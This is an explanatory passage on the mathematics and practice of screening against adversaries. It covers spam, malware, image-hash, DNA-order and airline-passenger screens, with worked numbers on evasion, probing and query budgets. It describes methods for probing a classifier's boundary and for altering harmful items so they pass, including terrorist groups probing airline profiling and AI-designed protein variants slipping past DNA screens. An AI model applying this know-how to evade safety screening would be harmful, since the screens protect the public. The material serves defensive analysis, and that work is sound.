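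Suppose that a detector's scores for AI-written and human-written sentences again follow bell curves, with means 0.25 standard deviations apart. For one sentence, the total variation is about 0.1 and the lowest error at equal weights is 45%. Averaging the scores of n independent sentences multiplies the separation by the square root of n. With 100 sentences, the means are 2.5 standard deviations apart and the lowest error is 10.6%. With 400 sentences, the lowest error is 0.6%.

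The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent and that one source wrote them all. Sentences in an essay share a subject and a style, so each adds less evidence than an independent sentence would. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that Chakraborty and colleagues also derived a result for dependent samples. More text is not always available, however. A platform that suspects an account of posting AI-written reviews can examine hundreds of them, but a teacher may have only one essay, which the student may have partly rewritten.

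Both results still hold because they concern different amounts of evidence. The survey presents them together. A later survey, *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), repeats Sadasivan's bound and concludes that the best detector may barely beat guesswork when the two distributions are very similar, which is a weaker claim than saying detection is impossible. Chakraborty's reply still explains when detection becomes feasible, but it offers little help with a single short text. Neither theorem gives the distance between people's writing and that of current models, so neither is enough to predict how well a particular detector will work.

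### Matching items that an adversary can make identical

An adversary who imitates human writing changes how much the two classes overlap. The adversarial Bayes error is the lowest average error any classifier can reach when an adversary may first alter the items within a stated limit. Two groups calculated it with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to match one distribution with another.

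If an adversary can alter a harmful item and a benign one until they are identical, a classifier must give both the same label and will be wrong about at least one. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) built their result in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* on such pairs. The more pairs one can form without reusing an item, the more errors every classifier must make.

Suppose three benign items score 0, 1 and 2 and three harmful ones score 2.5, 4 and 5. If the adversary can move any item by up to half a point, it can give the benign item at 2 and the harmful one at 2.5 the same score. No other benign and harmful items are within a point of each other, so every classifier must risk at least one error in six, and a threshold of 3 risks exactly one. If items can move by a full point, the adversary can match the benign item at 2 with the harmful one at 4, and the benign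 item at 1 with the harmful one at 2.5, which raises the minimum to two errors in six.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof of a similar theorem. They call the limit on each alteration ε. Matching a harmful item with a benign one costs nothing if the two are at most 2ε apart, since each can move halfway, and costs 1 otherwise. Let D be the average cost of the cheapest complete matching, or the share of items left without a close enough partner. With equal class weights,

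adversarial Bayes error = (1 − D) / 2

In the six-item example with half-point moves, two-thirds of the items have no close partner, so the formula gives one-sixth. When ε is zero, only identical items count as close partners, so D is the total variation distance and the formula becomes the one for ordinary Bayes error.

It is easy to show that every free match forces an error, but harder to prove that a classifier can avoid all other errors. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that, for a finite set of items, the harder result is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem, an old theorem about pairing points in two groups. Their own proof extends it to continuous distributions.

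In most screening, only the side with harmful items has a reason to move them. A smuggler repacks a bag to get past the scanner, while an ordinary passenger has no reason to make a bag look more suspicious. If only harmful items can move, each must cover the whole distance to its benign partner, so the two can match only if they are at most ε apart, instead of 2ε. With moves of up to one point in the six-item example, only the items at 2 and 2.5 still match, and the minimum falls back to one error in six.

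In the million-item example, the equal-weight minimum likewise rises from 6.7% to 15.9% if every harmful item can lower its score by 1. No classifier can do better, because the adversary can shift the harmful curve down by 1, leaving the means only two standard deviations apart. A threshold of 1 achieves this minimum. If benign scores could also rise by 1, the means would be one standard deviation apart and the minimum would be 30.9%.

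Resetting the threshold undoes only a small part of this damage. If the operator leaves it at 1.5, the shift raises the equal-weight error to 18.8%. Moving it to 1 lowers the error to 15.9%, still more than twice what it was before the attack. If the harmful items could move by 3, the two curves would coincide and no classifier could do better than chance.

Practical classifiers may be far from these limits. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated lower bounds for three standard image sets, including CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and compared them with the error rates of the best attack-resistant neural networks of the time. The gap widened as the permitted alterations grew, especially on CIFAR-10, so the networks made many more errors under attack than the bound required. Pydi and Jog also found bounds above zero for several image sets, which means that even a classifier that had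 memorised all the images would fail on some permitted alterations.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used optimal transport to derive further limits of this kind. It also used them to suggest that designers alter the data as an adversary would and then train a classifier on it normally.

The theorem does not specify how far a real adversary can move an item, so that limit has to come from experiments on evasion. For small changes to an image, it might be a maximum difference in each pixel. Emails and requests to AI models have no equally natural measure of distance, and a change that lowers the score may also make the item useless to its sender.

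### When harmful items are rare as well as mobile

All of these formulas use equal class weights. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) covers unequal weights, for two bell curves of the same width and an adversary who can move items of both classes by up to ε. The best classifier under attack is the one that would be best without an attack if each mean were ε closer to the midpoint.

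When the classes have equal weight, an attack that moves both means inward leaves the best threshold at the midpoint. The same classifier is therefore best with and without an attack, although it makes more errors under attack. With unequal weights, the best threshold under attack differs from the best threshold without one, so an operator has to choose which situation to prepare for, even with unlimited data and computing power.

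Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with means one standard deviation either side of zero. One item in five belongs to the rarer class, and the adversary may move any item by half a standard deviation. Their formulas give these error rates:

| Threshold chosen for | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack (0.69) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| An attack (1.39) | 13.7% | 18.6% |

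A rule that always chose the more common class would be wrong 20% of the time. Under attack, the classifier designed for no attack is wrong more often than that. The classifier designed for an attack is wrong slightly less than 20% of the time, but only because it flags fewer cases. When there is no attack, it catches 35% of the rarer class, while the classifier designed for no attack catches 62%.

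The effect is much stronger at the base rates usual in screening. Dobriban and colleagues show that an attack has the same effect on the best decision rule as a more extreme class imbalance. In the million-item example with equal costs, if items of both classes can move by half a point, the best threshold rises from 4.57 to 6.1. Without an attack, the best threshold would be that high if only about one item in a million were harmful.

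The best response to evasion may instead be a lower threshold, if a miss costs enough more than a false positive to offset the imbalance between benign and harmful items. Suppose again that only harmful items move, by 1. If the two errors cost the same, the best threshold rises from 4.57 to 5.6, and the classifier will probably catch none of the 100 harmful items. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false positive, the best threshold falls from 1.5 to 1. The classifier then catches 84 of the 100, but it flags 158,639 benign items instead of 66,801, and the total cost of its errors rises from about 134,000 units to 317,000.

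## Evasion: how adversaries move harmful items across the boundary

Evasion means altering a harmful item so that it scores below the threshold. Every alteration takes money or effort, or makes the item less harmful and therefore less useful to its sender. How far an adversary alters an item depends on these drawbacks. For example, a spammer who disguises an advertisement too heavily will no longer sell anything with it.

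Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used a simple formula for this cost. If x is the original item and x′ the altered one,

cost = a₁ × |x′₁ − x₁| + a₂ × |x′₂ − x₂| + …

where a₁ is the price of changing the first feature by one unit, a₂ the price for the second, and so on. An evader who knows the classifier looks for the cheapest change that brings the score below the threshold, and makes it only if it costs less than getting through is worth. Items that would pass anyway stay as they are. Items that score far above the threshold are not worth disguising.

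In the million-item example, suppose that adversaries will lower the score of any harmful item by up to one point to get it through. At a threshold of 2, every harmful item that originally scored below 3 now passes. Since 3 is the mean score of harmful items, the classifier misses 50 of the 100 harmful items instead of 16. To catch 84 again, the operator must lower the threshold to 1 and flag 158,639 benign items instead of 22,748. About one in 1,900 flagged items is then harmful.

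At a threshold of 2, the classifier misses 50 harmful items. Of these, 16 would have passed unaltered, and 34 passed only because their senders altered them. Researchers divide the error under attack into natural error, which covers the first group, and boundary error, which covers the second. Boundary error gets its name because it depends on how many items are close enough to the boundary for senders to move them across it.

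Because each point of score reduction takes effort, evaders lower scores no further than necessary, and those 34 items end up just below 2. An operator who noticed this could lower the threshold to 1.9, which would catch 86 harmful items and add about 6,000 false positives. But the evaders would soon lower their items' scores a little further, and the classifier would then catch only 54.

Making evasion harder has a more lasting effect. If each point took twice as much effort to remove, the evaders could remove only half a point. A threshold of 2 would then miss 31 harmful items instead of 50, without flagging any more benign ones.

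### Anticipating the spammer's reply

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues designed a spam filter to account for the changes that would let a spammer evade it with the least effort. They started from naive Bayes, a standard filter of the time, which adds up the logarithms of the words' likelihood ratios as if words occurred independently and flags the message if the total exceeds a cut-off. Each change a spammer could make takes some effort and lowers the total by a certain amount. Finding the set of changes that gets a message past the filter with the least effort is a form of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but an approximate method took half a second or less per message on average.

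The new filter works backwards from each incoming message to find the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into it, then adds up their probabilities. It uses this sum, instead of the figure from unaltered spam, as the probability that spam would look like this message. The probability for legitimate mail stays the same, because legitimate senders do not alter their messages in this model.

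Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one unit for each word added or replaced. In a separate test, the spammer instead lost a tenth of a unit for each character added. The table gives the results when a false positive counted ten times as much as a missed spam message.

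| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer could add 20 words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the new filter did as well as if the spammer had changed nothing. The new filter also had fewer false positives. It flagged one legitimate message in the synonym test and none in the others, while the ordinary filter flagged two in every test.

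These results depend on the spammer behaving as the model predicts. Spammers in the model always disguise a message when doing so benefits them, so the new filter treats an undisguised message full of spam words as probably legitimate. It would therefore let through ordinary spam that the sender had not disguised.

The model also assumes that each side fully knows the other's costs and that the spammer fully knows the original filter. Lowd and Meek called the assumption about the filter unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the contest continue for several rounds of added words, it did not reach a stable state. The words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. Once they lost that association, the spammer used them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

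### When honest people must change too

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studied a similar contest over decisions about people, in areas such as employment and education. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant, having seen it, may change some features at a cost before being classified. The difficulty of Jury's task depends on the form of that cost. Costs are "separable" if the cost of a change is the difference between one number attached to the new features and another attached to the old ones. For separable costs, the paper gives efficient learning algorithms whose error comes arbitrarily close to the minimum. It also proves that for costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, so a fast method probably does not exist.

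More data may not help either. A family of classifiers is "learnable" if some fixed number of examples is enough to find a nearly optimal classifier in it, for any population. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a learnable family can stop being learnable once people respond to the classifier, even when the costs of responding are very simple.

When a classifier is adjusted to counter evasion, honest people may also have to alter their features. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone who scores at least 50 is qualified. If nobody could change their score, a bar at 50 would make no mistakes. If people can add up to two points, applicants at 48 and 49 can also clear that bar, so the designer raises it to 52. Every decision is again correct, but qualified people at 50 and 51 must now raise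 their scores to 52. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the average effort or money that qualified people must spend to be classified correctly.

The same thing happens in the million-item example if honest senders can also lower their scores by up to 1. At a threshold of 1, everything that originally scored below 2 can pass. The classifier catches 84 harmful items and flags 22,748 benign ones, so its error rates are the same as they were at a threshold of 2 before anyone altered anything. But 135,891 honest senders who would have passed without changes at a threshold of 2 have had to lower their items' scores, by 0.38 points on average, and the false positive rate does not include that extra work.

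### Scanning images on phones

Encrypted messaging prevents a platform from checking images for illegal content, so companies and governments have proposed checking them on the sender's phone. The phone would compute a perceptual hash, a short signature that changes little when the image changes little, and compare it with the hashes of known illegal images. The operator sets the maximum distance between hashes that counts as a match, and raising that limit has the same effect as lowering the score threshold in other classifiers.

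Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, measured how well five hashing algorithms withstood evasion. They used about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a public research collection, in place of real messages. In each of ten runs, 100,000 of these served as the database of illegal images. They slightly altered 1,000 of the database images, keeping the content recognisable, and used another 500,000 photographs to measure false positives. More than 99.9% of the altered images escaped detection because their hashes differed from the originals' by more than the matching limit, even at limits probably too loose for practical use.

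They then estimated how many innocent images each limit would flag per day on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion images a day in 2017:

| Hashing algorithm | Tightest limit | Middle limit | Loosest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| pHash, continuous version | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
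| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

Loosening the limit on PDQ, an algorithm from Facebook, increases the number of innocent images flagged more than a thousandfold, but it increases the difficulty of evasion far less. Even at the loosest limits, a barely visible change was enough to evade detection for 73% to 100% of the images, depending on the algorithm.

A loose limit catches some altered images because they resemble other entries in the database by chance. With a database of 500,000 images and the loosest limit, only 3.4% of altered images escaped pHash and 23.4% escaped PDQ. But innocent images also match entries by chance, so such a limit flags a large share of everything people send. In the experiments with 100,000 entries, an altered illegal image was about as likely to be flagged as an innocent one, so a flag did almost nothing to distinguish the two.

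Waiting for several matches before flagging a user doesn't solve this problem. In a simple model by Jain and colleagues, a person who sends 900 innocent images and 100 altered illegal ones is about as likely to reach any given number of matches as a person who sends 1,000 innocent images.

The daily totals are rough, since holiday snaps and screenshots may not resemble ImageNet photographs. A larger database would raise them. With 500,000 entries instead of 100,000, PDQ's false positive rate at the tightest limit was 0.11%, or about 5 million images wrongly flagged a day. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has reported a database of 47.2 million entries.

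### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make custom DNA check each order for sequences that could produce a dangerous protein or come from a dangerous pathogen. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI-designed variants of such proteins would get past the screening software. According to the German news report *Study* (heise online), the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants with open-source AI and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, and thousands went undetected.

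The researchers then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to update the software, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on co-author Eric Horvitz's website. GlobalSpec, an engineering trade site, reported that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

Wittmann and colleagues emphasised the improvement in detecting variants more likely to work as the original protein does. Under the cost model, these are the right variants to watch, because a variant that no longer works has no value to an attacker even if the screen misses it. However, the likelihood of working was predicted by computer, so nobody knows how many of the variants, detected or missed, would actually be dangerous.

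A detection rate of 97% does not measure how many legitimate orders the updated tools flag. In the million-item example, the operator could catch 97% of unaltered harmful items by lowering the threshold to 1.12, but the false positive rate would be 13%. An update that lets the software recognise dangerous proteins in a new form could reach the same detection rate with a much lower false positive rate.

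### Features that are expensive to fake

Another way to resist evasion is to judge items by features that evaders cannot easily change, which usually means giving up some information. In the million-item example, suppose the classifier has a second, independent measurement as informative as the first. A threshold halfway between the two means of the combined score catches 98 harmful items and flags about 17,000 benign ones. If evaders can effortlessly make the second measurement look benign, and all of them do, the same classifier catches only 50. A classifier that ignores the second measurement catches 93 whether or not anyone fakes it, but flags 66,801 benign items. The operator therefore gets about 50,000 extra false positives, even on days when nobody tries to evade the screen.

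Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, measured this trade-off on Windows programs. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they chose because an attacker without the malware's source code would find them hard to change. They ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malware samples that the detector had caught. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, EMBER gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.962, and the detector still caught 81% of the samples under every attack. The 40 features gave an area of 0.946, and the detector still caught 98.5%.

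Choosing those features took expert knowledge of what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues also tried a method that needed no expert. They collected 1,033 examples of altered malware and dropped every feature that any alteration had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features had an area under the curve of 0.952, and none of the attacks succeeded. The result covers only the kinds of alteration in the examples, and an attacker with more than a minute, or with a new technique, might do better.

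### Detectors that ignore signs of innocence

Many features are easy to change in one direction only. A malware author can add a harmless library to a program but may not be able to remove one that the malware needs. A monotone detector takes advantage of this asymmetry. Its score can rise but never fall when a feature value increases, so adding material to a malicious file cannot help it pass. This holds no matter how much the evader adds or how well they know the detector.

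In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues built such a detector for Windows programs. They reviewed 13 categories of features from an earlier detector. An attacker who knew that earlier detector could evade it by changing five features on average. They kept all or part of eight categories, including the libraries a program loads and the files it opens. They dropped others, such as the internet addresses it contacts, because an attacker can change those at will.

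The monotone detector caught 62% of malware at a false positive rate of 1% on a collection of more than a million programs. Incer and colleagues reported that its detection rate was about 13% lower than that of an unrestricted classifier, a difference they called the cost of security. The unrestricted classifier must have caught about 71% of malware if the 13% is a proportion, or about 75% if it is a number of percentage points.

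Monotone detectors lose accuracy because they cannot lower a program's score for signs that it is benign. If a benign program has all the suspicious features of a piece of malware, plus many signs of ordinary use, an unrestricted classifier can use those signs to tell them apart. A monotone detector must score the benign program at least as high as the malware, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign program.

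Microsoft deployed monotone models in its antivirus service in late 2018. The models detected less malware than unrestricted ones, so the company ran both kinds and combined their results with another model. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that nothing else caught. This is good evidence that attackers were using benign features to get past the other models. Microsoft did not say how many harmless programs the monotone models blocked.

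Microsoft's experience also shows that a feature may be easier to fake than designers expect. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures among their features because it is hard to get malware signed by a trusted authority. Microsoft found several malware families with valid signatures, in many cases because the attackers had obtained certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses. LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in early 2019, also carried a trusted signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignored certificates.

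Gimenez and colleagues proved that any detector that resists a given set of alterations can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. The proof constructs those features from the resistant detector's own scores, so it doesn't help anyone find such a detector. In their experiments, the monotone constraint made detection much worse and added little protection beyond what the choice of features provided. On the 40 hard-to-change features, monotone decision trees withstood every attack but had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.76. Unrestricted trees on the same features had an area of 0.92 and withstood the attacks on 99% of the samples.

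In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tried to reduce that drawback. Using almost 225,000 Android apps from Google Play, they trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They reported results for the 30 months to December 2024. Evaders could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app. Random additions, made with no knowledge of the detector, got an average of 62% of detected malware past the non-monotone detectors. An evader with full knowledge of the detector got at least 95% past every non-monotone detector except one, which let through 64%. In every test, the monotone detectors still caught all the malware they had caught before the additions.

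The cost appears in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which falls if either gets worse. Without any attack, the scores were:

| Type of detector | F1 without the constraint | F1 with the constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees (the method of Incer and colleagues) | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
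| MalSets (the new design) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

MalSets first converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's features, so adding a feature can raise a value but never lower one. It then combines those values with weights that cannot be negative. The first step can learn freely from both benign and malicious apps, so the constraint hurts performance less than in a neural network where every weight must be positive.

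MalSets also uses every feature in an app, while the other detectors use a fixed list of 10,000 features from the training year. Herzog and colleagues found that monotone detectors limited to that list could not separate 32% of the malware from benign apps that shared its features. With all the features, the share fell to 3%. Much of the loss of accuracy that earlier work attributed to security therefore came from using too few features.

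The guarantee covers only additions. Evaders can still remove or disguise the malicious parts of an app, though this usually takes more work because the app must still function. Evasion is now harder, but Herzog and colleagues did not measure by how much.

### Training on altered items

Adversarial training applies the evader's alterations to harmful items in advance, labels the results as harmful, and adds them to the training data. The classifier then learns to flag the region where evaders' items are likely to fall. Any benign items already in that region become false positives. If the classifier has only one score, adversarial training just lowers the threshold. With many features, it can also shift weight towards those that are harder to change. How many errors this adds depends on how much useful information those features contain.

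*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) noted that, in previous work, retraining on altered samples had drastically increased false positives. It proposed keeping the false positive rate low by protecting only against small changes to a file's structure. This narrower guarantee causes fewer false positives because fewer benign files are within a small change of a malicious one, but it does not cover evaders who can make larger changes.

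Gimenez and colleagues found no such penalty in 2025. After adversarial training on the EMBER features, decision trees withstood about 95% of the attacks, up from 75%, and the area under the ROC curve barely changed, from 0.975 to 0.976. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because the area averages over all false positive rates, from zero to 100%, whereas a malware detector must work at 1% or less. At its usual detection rate, a detector could flag several times as many harmless files with hardly any change in the area.

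Herzog and colleagues tested something close to adversarial training over a longer period. They altered every malicious app from January 2022 onwards and let the detectors learn from the altered apps that human analysts labelled each month. This cut the share of malware that got past a neural detector called DRMD from 100% to 26%, counting only malware it would have caught unaltered. DRMD's F1 score was 32.3, compared with 43.6 without an attack. The training did not help an older linear detector, DREBIN, which still missed all the malware it would have caught unaltered.

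The version of MalSets without the monotone constraint did better than either. It let 24.5% of detected malware through and had an F1 score of 36.7, just below the monotone version's 38.4. When the evaders kept altering each app until it was also unlikely to be chosen for human labelling, the unconstrained version's F1 score fell to 30.3, while the monotone version's stayed at 38.4. Without an attack, the unconstrained version scored almost ten points higher. An operator choosing between them therefore needs to know how many malware authors will adapt, but the experiment covers only the cases where all of them do or none do.

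## Probing: how adversaries locate the boundary

Evaders who want to alter an item no more than necessary must know where the boundary is. Those without inside knowledge can look for it by probing, which means submitting items and observing which ones the screen flags. Suppose a sender has one message that a filter passes and one that it flags, and can write versions at any point between the two. If the boundary crosses that range once, testing the middle version shows which half contains it. Ten such tests, each halving the remaining range, narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the original range. A result the sender could have predicted, such as a pass for an obviously innocent message, gives almost no information.

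### Finding a passenger whom the profile never selects

Probing can also reveal which people a screen does not flag. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at MIT, applied this idea to CAPPS, the program that selected airline passengers for extra checks. Its profile was secret, but by 2002 passengers could tell when they had been selected, because staff might search their hand luggage, question them or send them to a separate queue. A terrorist group could therefore send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing prohibited, and note who was selected. For the real attack, it would use someone who had never been selected.

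Suppose a fixed profile selects each member of a group of five with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that it selects all five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, so the group has a 92% chance of finding at least one member the profile does not select. That person will face only the airport's random checks.

Whether profiling is then worse than random selection depends on how many checks the profile uses up. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that an airport could search 8% of passengers thoroughly, choosing either all of them at random or 6% by profile and 2% at random. They also assumed, arbitrarily, that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and the basic check 25% of the time. Random selection then catches 29% of attackers, whatever the group does. Profiling catches 26% plus half the probability that the profile selects the attacker. The two methods catch the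 same share of attackers when that probability is 6%, which is also the share of all passengers whom the profile selects.

| How the group chooses its attacker | Chance that the profile selects the attacker | Attackers caught with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Without probing | 60% | 56% |
| After probing with five members | 7.8% | 29.9% |
| After probing with six members | 4.7% | 28.3% |
| After unlimited probing | 0% | 26% |

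The rows for five and six members assume that the group attacks even if the profile selects everybody. On these figures, profiling is far better than random selection against a group that does not probe, and slightly worse against one that probes with six or more members.

One trip without being selected may not show that a member of a terrorist group can avoid selection on the next, because CAPPS picked the highest scorers on each flight, so the result also depended on the other passengers. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated this using bell curves for the scores of terrorists and other passengers. If the group required four trips without selection before an attack, profiling did worse than random selection, and after six trips the profile was useless. Making the profile better at separating terrorists from other passengers hardly changed the result.

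*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) questions two of these assumptions: that the group has an unlimited supply of members, and that the profile judges them independently. Independence implies that intelligence services cannot recognise connections between members. In the extreme case, a profile based on something they all share would select either all of them or none, and the chance of finding an unselected member would fall from 92% to 40%.

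Martonosi and Barnett also argued that probing can prevent an attack. They imagined a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The profile has a 60% chance of selecting him for the thorough check, which stops him 85% of the time. Otherwise he gets the basic check, which stops him 20% of the time. If he attacks without probing, he succeeds 41% of the time. If he probes first and is selected, he gives up, because his chance of success would be only 15%. He attacks in the other 40% of cases and succeeds in 80% of those, so his overall chance of success falls to 32%.

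This effect holds only if he acts alone. If he has one accomplice whose selection is independent of his, the chance that at least one of them goes unselected is 64%. Their chance of success is then 51%, higher than without probing.

Both papers favour improving the basic check, because probing cannot identify anyone who escapes a check that everybody receives. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising the check's detection rate from 25% to 40% increases the share of attackers caught under random selection from 29% to 43%.

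### How many queries an evader needs

In the theory of probing, a query is a submitted item whose result the adversary observes. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an adversary needs to find an item that passes and whose weighted sum of changes, described earlier, is only slightly above the minimum needed to pass. They considered a problem manageable for the adversary if the number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, for example as its square, rather than exponentially.

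Their main results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and flag the item if the total exceeds a threshold. When features can vary continuously, an adversary can estimate all the weights with a manageable number of queries. The easiest evasion then changes only the feature that lowers the score most relative to the difficulty of changing it. When features are simply present or absent, like words in an email, even determining whether a particular word can ever affect the result is NP-hard. If all changes are equally difficult, however, the adversary can still find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

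Lowd and Meek tested this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or disguise words from a limited list and see whether each test message got through. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs and gives medians over those that found a starting point.

| Words available to the spammer | Type of filter | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
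| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

In more than half of these runs, the spammer's message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum required to evade the filter. Keeping the weights secret therefore did little to increase the number of changes, and mainly meant that the spammer had to send thousands of test messages first. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the spammer never found a word that changed the result. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually avoid this by starting from a different pair of messages.

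*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers for which either the flagged items or the passed items form a convex set, meaning that everything on the straight line between two members is also a member. These include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere around normal behaviour. Learning the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries, but an evader needs to find only one item that passes and differs little from the one they wanted to submit.

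When the flagged set is convex and costs add up across features, the evader can test whether a given budget is enough by spending all of it on one feature at a time, in each direction. If the classifier flags every one of these items, the budget is too small, because any item that splits it among several features lies between them and is also flagged. If one of the items passes, the budget is sufficient and the evader can try a smaller one. With 100 features, testing each budget takes at most 200 queries. An evader who initially knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,000 can get within 10% of it in seven rounds, or at most 1,400 queries.

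The result depends heavily on how changes to separate features are combined into one measure. If the measure is instead the straight-line distance between the original item and the altered one, Nelson and colleagues proved that an evader facing the worst classifier of this kind needs exponentially many queries. With 100 features, their formula gives at least 10³⁷ queries to come within 10% of the minimum distance. For an evader who accepts twice the minimum distance, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 1.3 million queries, and more may be needed.

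Lowd and Meek also described a classifier that passes only two of the possible feature combinations. An adversary who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of combinations. Such a classifier would make a poor mail filter because it would flag nearly all legitimate mail.

The results that favour evaders assume that the classifier never changes during the search and always gives the same answer to the same item. They also assume that the adversary knows the features, can make unlimited queries, and can produce a real item with any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that real adversaries may see only some of the classifier's answers, and that turning desired feature values into a working email is generally difficult. They left open whether the search would succeed against a classifier that adapts to the queries.

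An adversary who owns a copy of the screen can query it unnoticed as many times as time allows. According to UC San Diego, researchers bought a government-surplus full-body scanner on eBay and tested it in a laboratory. Airports had used the model, the Secure 1000, until 2013. Keeping its official evaluation secret had not made the scanner resistant to attackers who study a screen and adapt to it.

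### Rationing the answers

An operator who controls access to the screen can make each answer less informative. If the score is a weighted sum of 100 features, an adversary who sees exact scores can calculate every weight from 101 answers. An adversary who sees only whether an item passes needs several answers for each feature. Hiding the scores slows a prober down, but the theorems above already assume yes-or-no answers. It also prevents honest senders from seeing whether a wrongly flagged message was borderline or far over the threshold.

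Delaying the answers slows a search because each round depends on the result of the previous one. If the screen held every result for a day, the seven-round search would take a week. Honest users would also have to wait a day, which might be acceptable for software submitted to an app store but not for a conversation with an AI model.

Limits on attempts are easier to evade. The lowest median in Lowd and Meek's experiment was 9,000 queries. At 100 messages a day, an adversary with one account would need 90 days to send that many, but one who bought 90 accounts in bulk could finish in a day. A legitimate business that sends thousands of invoices may hit the limit every day.

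Closing accounts makes probing harder, but it also means that a few false positives can lose an honest user their account. In the million-item example, a threshold of 2 gives a false positive rate of 2.3%. Suppose the operator closes an account after five flags. A prober who has half their queries flagged would lose an account after about ten queries. If false positives were independent, about 8% of honest users would also lose their accounts within their first 100 items.

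In practice, false positives fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack. The student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study had 12.2% of their requests refused. At that rate, an honest defender would almost certainly have lost the account after 100 requests.

### Recognising a series of linked queries

Probing usually produces many nearly identical items, so an operator can look for the series instead of judging each item alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) believed the scheme in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* was the first to use a history of queries to detect someone constructing an evading input. It stores each query as a list of numbers representing its content and measures how close each new query is to its nearest stored neighbours. Unusually close neighbours suggest that somebody is searching for the boundary.

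*Blacklight* (2020) criticised the scheme because comparing queries took so much computation that the detector cleared its history after each detection. In tests on small photographs, the detector caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. Blacklight compares hashes instead, to speed up the search for similar queries.

A similarity detector also has a threshold and makes the same two errors. A photographer may upload twenty shots of one scene, and a student may resubmit an essay after each small correction. If the detector flags such modest resemblance, it flags these people too. If it requires a closer match, probers can evade it by making their queries less alike. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper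 limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors. They noted that designers usually chose the similarity threshold by hand, based on what seemed to work.

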